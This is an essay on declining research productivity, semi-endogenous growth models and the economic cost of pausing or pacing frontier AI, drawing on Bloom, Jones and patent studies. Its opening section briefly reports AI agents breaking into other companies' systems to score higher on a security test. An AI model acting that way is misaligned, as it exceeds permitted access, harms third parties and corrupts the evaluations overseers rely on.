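# Declining research productivity and the costs and benefits of pausing AI

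## The question and the growth theory behind it

Living standards in rich countries rise over the long run mainly because research improves technology. Over the past century the amount of research has risen steeply, while growth has held steady or slowed. A researcher today therefore adds less to the growth rate than one did in the 1930s, which economists call a decline in research productivity.

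The decline in research productivity matters to the debate over whether to pause, or at least slow, the development of more capable AI. That debate became pressing in 2026. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI broke into other companies' systems to score higher on a security test. Afterwards even the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world might have to pace AI development, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause would have a drawback, because AI could make economies grow faster. Does falling research productivity make that drawback larger or smaller?

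Declining research productivity could weaken or strengthen the case for pausing AI. If human research yields less and less growth, living standards may stagnate unless AI systems take over the research, and a pause would then delay the main remaining source of growth. But AI systems would face the same increasingly hard problems. If they run into the same diminishing returns, AI will add little to growth, and little growth will be lost by postponing it.

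### Productivity and ideas

In the 1950s the economist Robert Solow wrote a country's output Y as

Y = A · K^c · L^(1−c)

where K is capital (machines, buildings), L is labour, and c is a fraction that reflects how much capital matters. The multiplier A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Nobody observes A directly. Solow took the growth in output per worker, subtracted the part that extra capital per worker could account for, and attributed the remainder to A. Between 1909 and 1949, according to *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay on the history of these models, capital accounted for only an eighth of the rise in US output per worker. Nor could more capital have kept growth going alone. A country that keeps adding machines to the same workforce ends up spending all the extra output on maintenance.

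TFP is an imprecise measure of technology because it is a remainder. It also rises when firms organise themselves better, and an invention does not raise it until people use it. So even if AI were extremely good at inventing, much of the loss from a pause would show up years later, when its inventions would have spread.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained why A can keep growing when capital per worker cannot. Creating a new set of instructions has a cost, but any number of people can then use it at no extra cost. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and builds a factory to make it. A second, identical factory doubles output without a second design. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, its two factories would produce three times the original storage with twice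 as much of each input.

Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital per person. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) gives the example that a million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once.

### Why steady growth needs ever more research

How much growth does a given amount of research yield? Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth rate into two factors:

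growth rate of TFP = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort as the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number, and the paper found that in the United States it had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

Research productivity is a growth rate divided by a number of researchers, so it can fall even if scientists discover as much as before. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* illustrates this with a company that doubles in size every year. It starts with five salespeople, each of whom brings in $1 million a year, and a year later it has ten, each still bringing in $1 million. Its growth rate is still 100%, but dividing that by twice as many salespeople gives half the "sales productivity",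 although nobody has got worse at selling. Similarly, a fall in research productivity means that a fixed number of scientists no longer produces a fixed percentage of growth. Bloom and colleagues grant that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Whether a fixed number of scientists ought to deliver steady growth depends on the idea production function, the equation that turns research into new technology. With g for the growth rate of A, and S for research effort, Romer's version is

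g = α · S

where α is a constant. Research productivity here is α, and it never changes, because past discoveries help today's engineers just enough to keep percentage growth steady. Romer chose this form largely for convenience, called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and left it to the data whether research opportunities were petering out.

The data soon told against the equation. If g = α · S, five times as many researchers should bring five times the growth rate. The number of US scientists and engineers in research rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, and growth in income per person did nothing of the kind. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, therefore proposed a modified version in which research productivity can fall as technology advances. Leaving aside the chance that researchers duplicate one another's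 work, it reads

g = α · A^(−β) · S

The exponent β (beta) sets how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, the equation is Romer's. At β = 1, each doubling of technology halves research productivity. At β = 3, which Jones considers roughly consistent with the data for the US economy as a whole, each doubling cuts it to an eighth. Economists have suggested several reasons why β might be above zero. A new invention is worth something only if it beats the best existing one, and the best keeps improving. Newcomers to a field must also study longer than their predecessors did to reach its frontier.

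Steady growth is still possible under this equation, provided that research effort keeps growing. Suppose g is constant. The right-hand side must then be constant too, so the fall in A^(−β) has to cancel the rise in S. Since A grows at the rate g, A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β · g. Setting β · g equal to the growth rate of S gives

g = (growth rate of S) / β

With β = 3 and research effort growing 4.5% a year, technology grows 1.5% a year. Each year's 1.5% advance makes research 4.5% less productive, and 4.5% more research makes up for it. Growth tends towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. If technology grows faster than 1.5%, research productivity falls faster than research effort grows, so growth slows.

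Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the supply of researchers can expand, which the model takes as given. For human researchers, that ultimately depends on population growth. Ideas getting harder to find therefore doesn't cause stagnation unless research effort stops growing. If effort stayed at its present level instead of growing 4.5% a year, the equation implies that growth would fall from 1.5% to 0.75% in about 22 years and to 0.5% in about 44.

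AI enters the formula through S. Software researchers do not depend on birth rates, so they could keep research effort growing after the supply of people runs short. A pause might therefore sacrifice a lot of growth. But the loss might be small, because the growth of research effort is divided by β. With β = 3, doubling the growth of research effort from 4.5% to 9% a year adds only 1.5 percentage points to growth. The article *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, on the OECD's AI website, defines an explosion as growth of 30% a year and judges it unlikely with a β of about 3. To sustain that rate, research effort would have to grow by about 90% a year.

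No human workforce could grow that fast, but one that runs on chips conceivably could for a while. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a scenario in which an AI lab's computing power doubles every six months, which is faster still. However, the formula does not determine how much research effort a given amount of computing power produces.

### Growth rates, levels and delays

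A one-time increase in research effort permanently raises the level of technology but only temporarily raises its growth rate. Suppose AI suddenly doubled research effort, which then went back to growing 4.5% a year. With β = 3, technology growth would jump from 1.5% to 3%, then gradually fall back, losing half the increase in nine years. Technology would end up 26% above its old path and grow at the old rate. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect, meaning a permanently higher growth rate, would require research effort itself to grow permanently faster.

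The distinction between a level effect and permanently faster growth may not matter much over a human lifetime, because the extra growth from a level effect can take centuries to fade. Jones calculates that an economy whose growth is slowing from 2% towards 1% gets halfway there in 14 years if β is 3, but takes 203 years if β is 0.2, the estimate for computer chips.

A temporary pause has a level effect of its own. Suppose AI would raise growth from 1.5% to 3% a year starting now, and a pause delays this by a year. Growth still reaches 3% after the pause, but output stays about 1.5% below the path it would have followed without the pause. This shortfall is the growth cost of the pause, meaning the consumption people lose because AI raises growth later.

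How long the shortfall lasts depends on how long growth continues. A commenter on the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes a 2014 post in which Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that material progress has limits and must eventually stop. If it does, the delayed economy will catch up, and humanity will have lost only the difference in the years before then.

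Even if a pause only delays AI's benefits for humanity, some people alive during it may never receive them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a father who died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. These calculations also assume that the pause ends. If it became a permanent ban, the world would forgo all the benefits of better AI.

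### What a pause can mean

Proposals for slowing AI range from a near-total halt to a few weeks' wait. At the strict end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, possibly for decades. Existing AI would stay in use, but Scher and colleagues accept that the plan gives up beneficial capabilities.

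Amodei's "pacing" is much milder. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but it proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one.

The length of such a measure is a poor guide to how much it slows AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. The group also estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, as Anthropic did in November 2026, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days,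 because other research would continue.

What happens to the idle computing power also matters. Gan compares six rules that a regulator might impose, two of which stop capability research altogether. One of these devotes all computing power to serving customers. The other gives capability research's share to safety research, so the pause adds to knowledge about safety as well as allowing more time. A separate rule takes computing power for safety research from the share that serves customers. This is nearly the reverse of a pause, because it restricts the use of AI but not the race for better models.

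From here on, a pause means a deliberate halt or slowing of the development of more capable frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day), while people go on using existing models. Charlie Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, similarly asks what the world would lose per unit of time if frontier training stopped but strong models stayed available and people could still adapt them with small amounts of extra training. Defining a pause this way lowers its cost, because firms would go on finding uses for existing models during the pause. The cost includes only the additional growth that better models would have brought.

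The potential benefit of a pause is a lower existential risk, meaning the chance of human extinction or a comparably irreversible catastrophe. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put this risk at around 10% for advanced AI. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei describes the trade as accepting growth of 9% instead of 10% and buying insurance with the difference. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much AI would add to growth, how long a pause would delay that growth, and how much the pause would lower the risk. The last is the hardest to estimate because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, whereas economists have a century of data on how research affects growth.

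A pause is also likely to sacrifice more growth when AI is more dangerous. If AI systems can multiply research effort many times over, each year of delay forgoes a great deal of growth. But Scher and colleagues most fear AI that can do research, because it could improve itself faster than anyone can control it. An economist who expects AI to run into steep diminishing returns would expect a pause to sacrifice less growth, but might also see less need for one.

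## The case that growth fades without AI, which makes a pause costly

The argument that a pause would be costly depends on two claims: that research productivity is falling throughout the economy, and that the number of human researchers will not keep growing fast enough to make up for it.

### Research productivity in the US economy

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured research output as average TFP growth in each decade. They measured research effort as US investment in "intellectual property products" divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Most of this investment is research and development, but it also includes software, books, music and films.

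Dividing research spending by a wage keeps rising salaries from looking like extra research. It also partly corrects for differences in talent. If labs hire the best people first, later recruits earn less, so each adds less to the total.

Measured this way, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, or 4.3% a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, TFP growth would have risen 23-fold too, but it fell by nearly half. Together these changes make up the 41-fold fall in research productivity, or 5.1% a year, which comes mostly from the rise in effort. With research productivity falling at this rate, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years just to keep growth steady. Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered, but this was the main interruption in the decline.

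National totals could be misleading, however. Suppose a research team of fixed size could improve any product by a steady percentage each year, but the economy kept adding products. The number of researchers would rise with the number of products while growth stayed the same, so research productivity would appear to fall even though every team did as well as before. Several economists built models of this kind in the late 1990s, and Bloom and colleagues tested the idea by looking at individual industries and firms.

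### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate of 35% a year stayed roughly constant for almost half a century. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. They found that maintaining the rate took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971, which means research productivity fell by 6.8% a year.

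The size of the fall depends on which spending counts. Many of these companies also do research unrelated to chips, and weighting each company's budget by its share of semiconductor patents reduces the fall to 8-fold. A broader definition raises it to 26-fold. In the 2020 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues also measured progress by the semiconductor industry's TFP instead of transistor counts, and found falls of between 5-fold and 13-fold.

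For agriculture, they compared yields per acre with public and private research on each crop. Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year with no sign of acceleration. The effective number of researchers working on better corn seed rose 23-fold. Research productivity across the crops fell by about 6% a year on average. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, effort rose more slowly and the average decline was about 4% a year, though cotton's research productivity rose by this broader measure.

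| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Research productivity, change per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | −5.1% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
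| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% | – |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | −10.1% | – |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. Approvals showed little trend while research effort rose ninefold. The number of new drugs per unit of effort fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth. Because output is measured here as a count rather than a percentage growth rate, the fall means that each researcher produced fewer drugs.

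Counting drugs gives minor and major ones equal weight, so the paper also estimated how many years of life people gained from falling death rates. It measured research effort by scientific publications, because data on research spending by disease were hard to obtain. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one.

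Measured using all cancer publications, research productivity fell 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006, compared with 4.8-fold using only trials. On the broader measure, productivity rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, so ideas in a young field may get easier to find before they get harder.

The evidence from listed US firms covers more industries but measures ideas less directly. Bloom and colleagues compared each firm's research spending with the growth of its sales, stock-market value, workforce and sales per worker. Measured by sales growth, research productivity fell ninefold for the 469 firms they could follow across three decades. It rose at about 12% of these firms and stayed roughly constant at fewer than 5%.

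Sales can grow or stall for reasons unrelated to research, and firms that survive for decades are an unusual group. The main sample also excludes decades in which a firm's output shrank, though research productivity still falls by a large amount when they are included. In the 2020 paper, Bloom and colleagues added census data on US manufacturers. Research productivity among these firms fell by 7.8% a year, or by 6% when research effort was measured by counting scientists instead of dividing research spending by a wage.

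Better measures of output would probably not reverse the result. Research effort in many of these cases doubles every 10 to 15 years, so the true growth rate would have to double just as often for research productivity to be constant. If official statistics missed one percentage point of growth every year, the trend would change little. Harder problems may not explain the whole fall, though, as Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be spending more on research that defends their market position.

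They also say their case studies cannot rule out that improving existing products gets harder while inventing entirely new kinds of product does not. In that case, growth could still be steady if all the extra researchers had gone into improving existing products. They consider this unlikely, because it is hard to see why the number of people inventing new products would stay constant as the population grows.

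### Why chips have a low β

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the US economy as a whole, yet chips have a much lower β because β measures the fall in research productivity per unit of progress, not per year. In chips, research productivity fell 6.8% a year while transistor counts grew 35% a year, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell 5.1% a year while technology grew only about 1.5% a year, so β is 3.4.

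By 2014, chip research productivity had fallen 18-fold while the number of transistors had doubled about 21 times. With a β of 3, productivity would fall by the same factor after technology improved only 2.6-fold.

Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept adding researchers despite the falling returns because computing is so widely useful. Fields with a high β may instead progress slowly even as their research budgets grow.

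The economy's β is less certain than these divisions suggest. Part of the measured fall in research productivity comes from the slowdown in TFP growth. Dividing the 4.3% growth of research effort by 1.5%, as in the steady-growth formula, gives a β of about 2.9. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, puts β at about 2 if doubling the number of researchers yields only 68% more discoveries because some repeat one another's work. Comparisons between fields also depend on units, since doubling the transistors on a chip need not double its value to users.

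### Why research effort may stop growing

Whether growth fades depends on where additional researchers will come from, and the sources of past growth give reason for doubt.

Jones broke down the growth of US income per person since the 1950s, which averaged about 2% a year. Rising education contributed about 0.5 percentage points and a rising share of people in work another 0.2. The other 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Jones attributes 0.3 of these to better use of workers' talents, such as the opening of skilled jobs to women and Black Americans. He attributes about 0.7 to a rising share of the workforce in research and only 0.3 to population growth.

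All of these sources except population growth must eventually run out. Americans born in the 1970s spent almost 14 years in education, twice as long as those born in the 1880s, but schooling has since levelled off. The share of people in work or in research cannot exceed 100%. Reducing discrimination adds growth only until discrimination no longer keeps anyone out of a suitable job. Jones calculates that if population keeps growing at 1% a year, long-run growth would be 0.3% a year, less than a sixth of the historical rate.

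Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The split between research and population growth depends on an assumption about how much additional researchers raise income, and official statistics probably miss some research, such as the work of starting a company. The slowdown in research effort is easier to observe. The number of US researchers grew 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth in the number of researchers fell from 4.1% to 2.8% a year. If these slower rates lasted, long-run economic growth would fall by about a third.

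Including China makes the slowdown look much milder. With Chinese and Russian researchers counted, growth fell only from 3.2% to 3% a year. It is unclear how many of the Chinese researchers were advancing the world's technology rather than catching up with it.

The world also has a lot of unused talent. Fewer than 10 million people, or one or two in every thousand, work full-time in research. As China, India and other countries grow richer, Jones thinks the number of researchers could rise three- to sevenfold, adding perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over a century. Women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016, and Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could raise US growth by up to 0.3 points. Even if these gains partly overlap, they could match or exceed the 0.3% that his calculation leaves. Untapped talent is therefore another possible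 replacement for the old sources of growth besides AI, although it will also run out eventually.

### The Empty Planet

Jones's figure of 0.3% assumes a growing population. To keep a population constant without immigration, women must have slightly more than two children on average. Between 2015 and 2020 the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain, according to United Nations figures that Jones uses. The world average was about 2.5 but falling.

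In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones asks what happens if the world's population shrinks indefinitely. In that outcome, which he calls the Empty Planet, living standards stop rising while humanity gradually dies out.

Suppose technology grows 1% a year today, and research effort shrinks by 1% a year because population does. In Romer's equation, where β is zero, the growth rate falls in proportion to research effort, from 1% to 0.6% after 50 years and 0.4% after 100. The gains shrink so fast that technology levels off at about 2.7 times its present level.

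If ideas get harder to find, it levels off sooner. Multiplying both sides of the idea production function, g = α · A^(−β) · S, by A^β shows that A^β rises in proportion to the total research that people have done. If research effort falls 1% a year forever, all future research adds up to only 100 years of work at today's level. The highest level that technology can reach is therefore

final A / present A = (1 + β · g / η)^(1/β)

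where g is today's growth rate and η (eta) is the rate at which research effort falls. With β = 3 and both g and η at 1%, technology ends up about 1.6 times as high as now. If researchers duplicate some of one another's work and β is 2, the figure is about 1.9. Living standards thus stop rising 60–90% above today's level. With β = 3, the formula implies that annual growth falls from 1% to about 0.5% in two decades and 0.3% in five.

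A small but stable population would avoid this outcome. It would keep making discoveries, and its living standards would rise without limit, although more and more slowly. In Jones's model, a society with a shrinking population may not be able to restore growth if it waits too long to adopt the best policy on births.

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler premise, that innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. A shrinking economy would therefore innovate less each year, since governments and companies have long tried to promote innovation in other ways without much success. If the economy halved every 60 years, all future innovation would equal only about 87 years' worth at today's pace. However, the economy might not shrink as fast as the population. As long as productivity rises quickly enough to make up for the lost workers, Hanson's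 premise implies no fall in innovation.

People also dispute how bad slower innovation would be. Technology would still improve, and each generation would be at least as well off as the one before. If both population and innovation halved, the number of discoveries per person per year would stay the same. Someone who cares about the average human life rather than how much progress occurs by a given date may see no loss in that.

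The Empty Planet assumes that birth rates stay low for centuries, and nobody can know whether they will. Jones notes that religious or cultural groups with large families may come to make up more of the population. The share of people in research could also rise. Tripling it would offset about 110 years of 1% annual population decline.

### From stagnation to an argument against pausing

Jones names AI and untapped human talent as reasons growth might not slow. Unlike better schools or fairer hiring, AI can keep adding to research effort for as long as people can build more chips or run models more efficiently. A long pause would give up much of this growth in research effort, perhaps when human research effort had stopped growing.

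In *Pause For Thought*, a review of a debate among people worried about AI, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) estimates about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world. But he thinks that if AI never arrives, there is a more than 50% chance that humanity will be dead or in severe decline within a century.

Economic stagnation is a secondary concern in this forecast. Alexander most fears that people will kill themselves with engineered diseases. If that doesn't happen, he expects some mixture of stagnation, authoritarian government and falling birth rates to impoverish the world. He expects these problems to take a few generations to become critical, and he normally worries little about them because he expects new technology to change the situation first.

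Readers of the essay replied that its sources did not support so high a chance of decline, since slower growth is still growth. Rising prices in sectors such as education and health care, which Alexander cites as a warning sign, have accompanied two centuries of progress and are largely a result of productivity growing faster in other industries. In an earlier article, Alexander himself wrote that the world's population would still be growing slightly in 2100.

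This reply weakens the forecast of collapse more than the forecast of fading growth. Bloom and colleagues' results and Jones's model concern how fast living standards improve, and neither implies that people will become poorer than they are now. An Empty Planet outcome with incomes 60% above today's would be disappointing, and eventually tragic, but the decline that Alexander fears would need some other cause.

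Alexander thinks short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the chance that AI turns out well without much increasing the risk of social collapse, and he does not conclude that AI companies should go as fast as possible. His argument applies mainly to a permanent ban, which he considers conceivable because governments often stop things just by making them burdensome. Regulation might slow progress in chips and algorithms so much that society loses the ability to develop advanced AI before it arrives.

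Matthew Barnett, who took part in the debate, had warned that a pause could become indefinite, citing temporary moratoria that became permanent and rules that kept companies from building nuclear power plants for decades. But in an email that Alexander published, Barnett argued that an indefinite worldwide ban on AI would require far more radical powers than restrictions on housing, because a city can ban new buildings even if its neighbours allow them, whereas a ban on AI fails if a single country permits training. He also thought a global AI ban was at least as plausible as the civilisational decline that Alexander predicts.

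### Diminishing returns for AI researchers

The same β presumably limits AI researchers too. Rearranging the idea production function for an economy that grows steadily at the rate g gives

A = (α · S / g)^(1/β)

Technology is thus proportional to S^(1/β). With β = 3, a one-off tenfold rise in research effort eventually raises technology by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15. This is a level effect, so the growth rate then returns to where it was.

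A factor of 2.15 is far less than 10, but at 1.5% a year, technology would take 51 years to improve that much. Part of that gain would come soon. If research effort suddenly rose tenfold and then resumed growing at 4.5% a year, technology would be about 60% above its old path after ten years and 85% above it after twenty. This assumes that the additional AI researchers are as good as human ones at every part of research, including experiments.

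Duplication changes the result only slightly, since with β at 2 and the duplication described above, the tenfold rise gives a factor of about 2.4. A more serious uncertainty is how strongly the number of researchers affects income. Jones assumes that income rises with the number of researchers to the power of one third, but he cites research on immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 that implies a power between 0.7 and 1.3. At 0.7, ten times as many researchers would make people five times as rich. Jones suspects that such studies exaggerate the effect because they compare regions, and one region's gain may partly be another's loss. He also notes that economists have done remarkably little work on measuring the effect.

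AI could replace lost human research effort despite diminishing returns. If the number of human researchers stopped growing and their contribution became small, AI research effort would have to double about every 15 years to keep technology growing at 1.5%, which is slow by the standards of computing. With a β of 3, rapidly accelerating growth is much harder to achieve than continued growth at the historical rate, unless automated research strongly increases its own supply. The case against a very long pause therefore does not require assuming explosive growth.

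### When fading growth would matter

A high β also makes growth fade faster once research effort stops growing. Suppose effort had been growing 4.5% a year and technology 1.5% a year, and then effort stopped growing. With β = 3, the idea production function gives the following losses relative to a world in which effort kept growing.

| Years without growth in research effort | Technology below its old path |
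|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 30 | 15% |
| 50 | 30% |

At first, the loss grows roughly with the square of the time. After one year, growth has barely slowed, so the loss is tiny. After 30 years, growth has slowed a lot and the earlier losses have accumulated. These figures include only the loss from fading growth, not any additional growth from better AI, which a pause would postpone from the start.

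The table's estimates also rest on the assumption that human research effort stops growing immediately, although the number of US researchers was still growing 2.1% a year in the latest figures Jones reports. The table therefore probably overstates the loss from a pause of a few years. It could understate the loss over a century, because a shrinking population would reduce research effort rather than hold it constant.

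Most proposed pauses are short on this scale. The open letter that started much of the public debate in 2023 asked for six months, and Amodei's proposed waiting periods last two or three months. Even a ten-year pause would lose only a few per cent of technology through fading growth. The fear of stagnation is a serious objection to restrictions that last a generation or more, such as the longest versions of the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. When Alexander tried drastic limits on computing power in an online forecasting tool in 2023, they delayed transformative AI from 2040 to 2070 at most. A 30-year delay would be long enough for the loss in the table to reach 15%.

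People could also offset part of the loss by using existing models for research. A pause on training better models would still allow people to build more chips and run more copies of these models. Research effort could then keep growing for some time even if the human workforce did not, but only on the parts of research that existing models do well.

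## The case that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find

Bloom and colleagues inferred research productivity for the economy as a whole from growth, without counting ideas. Anything else that slows growth, such as weak competition or slow adoption of new technology, would therefore look like a fall in research productivity.

In the magazine Asterisk, Karthik Tadepalli (2025) uses farming to illustrate the problem. Suppose seed companies keep breeding better varieties, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or think a new seed is too risky. Crop yields would stagnate while research spending rose, and the breeders would appear less productive even though they were as inventive as before.

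Bloom and colleagues suggest that a more accurate title for "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The answer to the second question could be yes even if ideas are as easy to find as ever.

How much we would lose by pausing AI depends on why research productivity has declined. If something outside research is holding growth back, adding AI researchers may not raise growth much.

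### Counting patents instead of growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patents as a direct measure of ideas. It links US patents to confidential census records covering nearly all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. The linked data made it possible to study how research leads to patents separately from how patents lead to growth. They show the familiar overall pattern, with research spending roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

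Fort and colleagues tested four possible meanings of "ideas are getting harder to find". The simplest is that firms get fewer patents per dollar of research, but patents per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by about half between the late 1970s and the 2010s. Earlier studies had found a decline, and so did Fort and colleagues when they looked only at publicly traded firms. But the share of patents they could match to such firms fell from 63% to 55%, and the share from manufacturers, the focus of much of the earlier research, fell from more than 70% to 30%.

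Bloom and colleagues divide spending by skilled wages instead of consumer prices, but this does not explain why their results differ. Skilled wages have risen faster than consumer prices, so using them would make measured research effort grow more slowly and patents per researcher rise even more.

An average can rise even if each additional dollar achieves less, so Fort and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of patents to research spending, which is the percentage increase in a firm's patents that accompanies a 1% increase in its research spending. This elasticity rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s. Doubling a firm's research spending goes with about 20% more patents at the earlier value and about 39% more at the later one.

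These estimates compare each firm with itself at other times, so they do not simply reflect more inventive firms spending more on research. They do not prove causation, because a firm may expand its research when it already has promising inventions. However, this bias could produce a rising elasticity only if it grew over time.

A third possibility is that all firms patent less over time for a given amount of research. Fort and colleagues tested this by combining three measures of patents with six measures of research inputs, four for all firms and two for publicly traded ones. They found a statistically significant long-term decline in only two of the 18 combinations.

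One of these two is the most obvious version of the test, which compares the number of patents with research spending. Patents grew much more slowly than expected from the rise in firms' research spending, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that this gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to find. The decline does not appear when they count citations instead, and for breakthrough patents it appears only in the second half of the period.

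### Whether patents capture the ideas that matter

Patents cover only some ideas, because firms keep other inventions secret and never patent many improvements in how they operate. Fort and colleagues grant that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and could be getting harder to find. The number of patents can also rise for reasons unrelated to invention, for example if the patent office becomes more lenient.

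To check whether firms were just patenting more trivial inventions, Fort and colleagues looked separately at breakthrough patents. The text of these patents differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that the invention was new and that others built on it. They use a measure developed by the economist Bryan Kelly and colleagues and count the top 5% of all patents since 1836 as breakthroughs. Tadepalli gives the telephone, the typewriter and frozen food as examples.

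Breakthroughs per research dollar rose over the period, but not steadily. They surged with personal computers and the internet in the late 1980s and 1990s, then dropped sharply, and had begun to recover by 2011, when the data end.

The breakthrough results are good evidence that patents have not simply become more trivial, but they don't cover unpatented ideas. They also depend heavily on computing. Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73% to 12%, while the share from firms in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, reached 37%.

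Fort and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues' findings in individual industries are consistent with a burst of invention that levels off as a field matures. Ideas may get harder to find within each field until researchers open a new one. Whether ideas get harder to find overall would then depend on how often a field like computing emerges, and four decades of data contain only one such burst.

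### The growth that patents do not explain

Fort and colleagues found that ideas have become more useful to the firms that have them, contrary to the fourth possibility. In 1977–82, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–17, the difference in growth was 3.7 points. If patents had become more trivial, this relationship should have weakened.

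The growth not explained by patents or by firms' size and age rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily, ending close to its level in the late 1970s. The next table shows a similar calculation for the total sales of patenting firms. Such firms make up less than 1% of all firms but account for between 28% and 72% of US sales growth, depending on the period.

| Period | Total sales growth | Part predicted by patents | Part predicted by employment | Other factors |
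|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5% | 1% | 9% | −15% |
| 1982–87 | 12% | 4% | 1% | 8% |
| 1987–92 | 27% | 2% | 6% | 19% |
| 1992–97 | 11% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| 2002–07 | 10% | 3% | −1% | 8% |
| 2007–12 | −6% | 2% | −5% | −3% |
| 2012–17 | 6% | 2% | 5% | −1% |

Part of the spike in 1987–92 occurred because the census began covering finance in 1992. Patents predicted some growth in every period, but the contribution of other factors turned negative after 2007.

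However, the steady contribution of patents also supports Bloom and colleagues. In Romer's model, tripling research would have roughly tripled the growth that comes from ideas. But patents predicted between 1% and 4% growth in each five-year period, with no clear upward trend, even though firms were doing much more research.

Fort and colleagues offer three explanations. Innovation is unpredictable, so its effects on growth may show up only over longer periods. Their data also leave out sales by US firms' foreign operations, where much manufacturing now takes place. The most important explanation is that more patents per dollar need not make the stock of patents grow faster. If a firm has 100 patents, ten new ones increase its stock by 10%, but once it has 200, ten more add only 5%.

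They do find that the growth rate of the total US patent stock rose over the period. But research spending tripled, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it stayed constant only if this growth rate also tripled.

The idea production function shows how both sides can be right. Multiplying g = α · A^(−β) · S by A gives the amount of new technology per year:

new technology per year = α · A^(1−β) · S

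With β = 1, a researcher adds the same amount to technology every year, however advanced it already is. But each doubling of technology halves the percentage growth that the researcher produces. Constant or slightly rising patents per dollar therefore don't imply that β is zero, the value in Romer's model.

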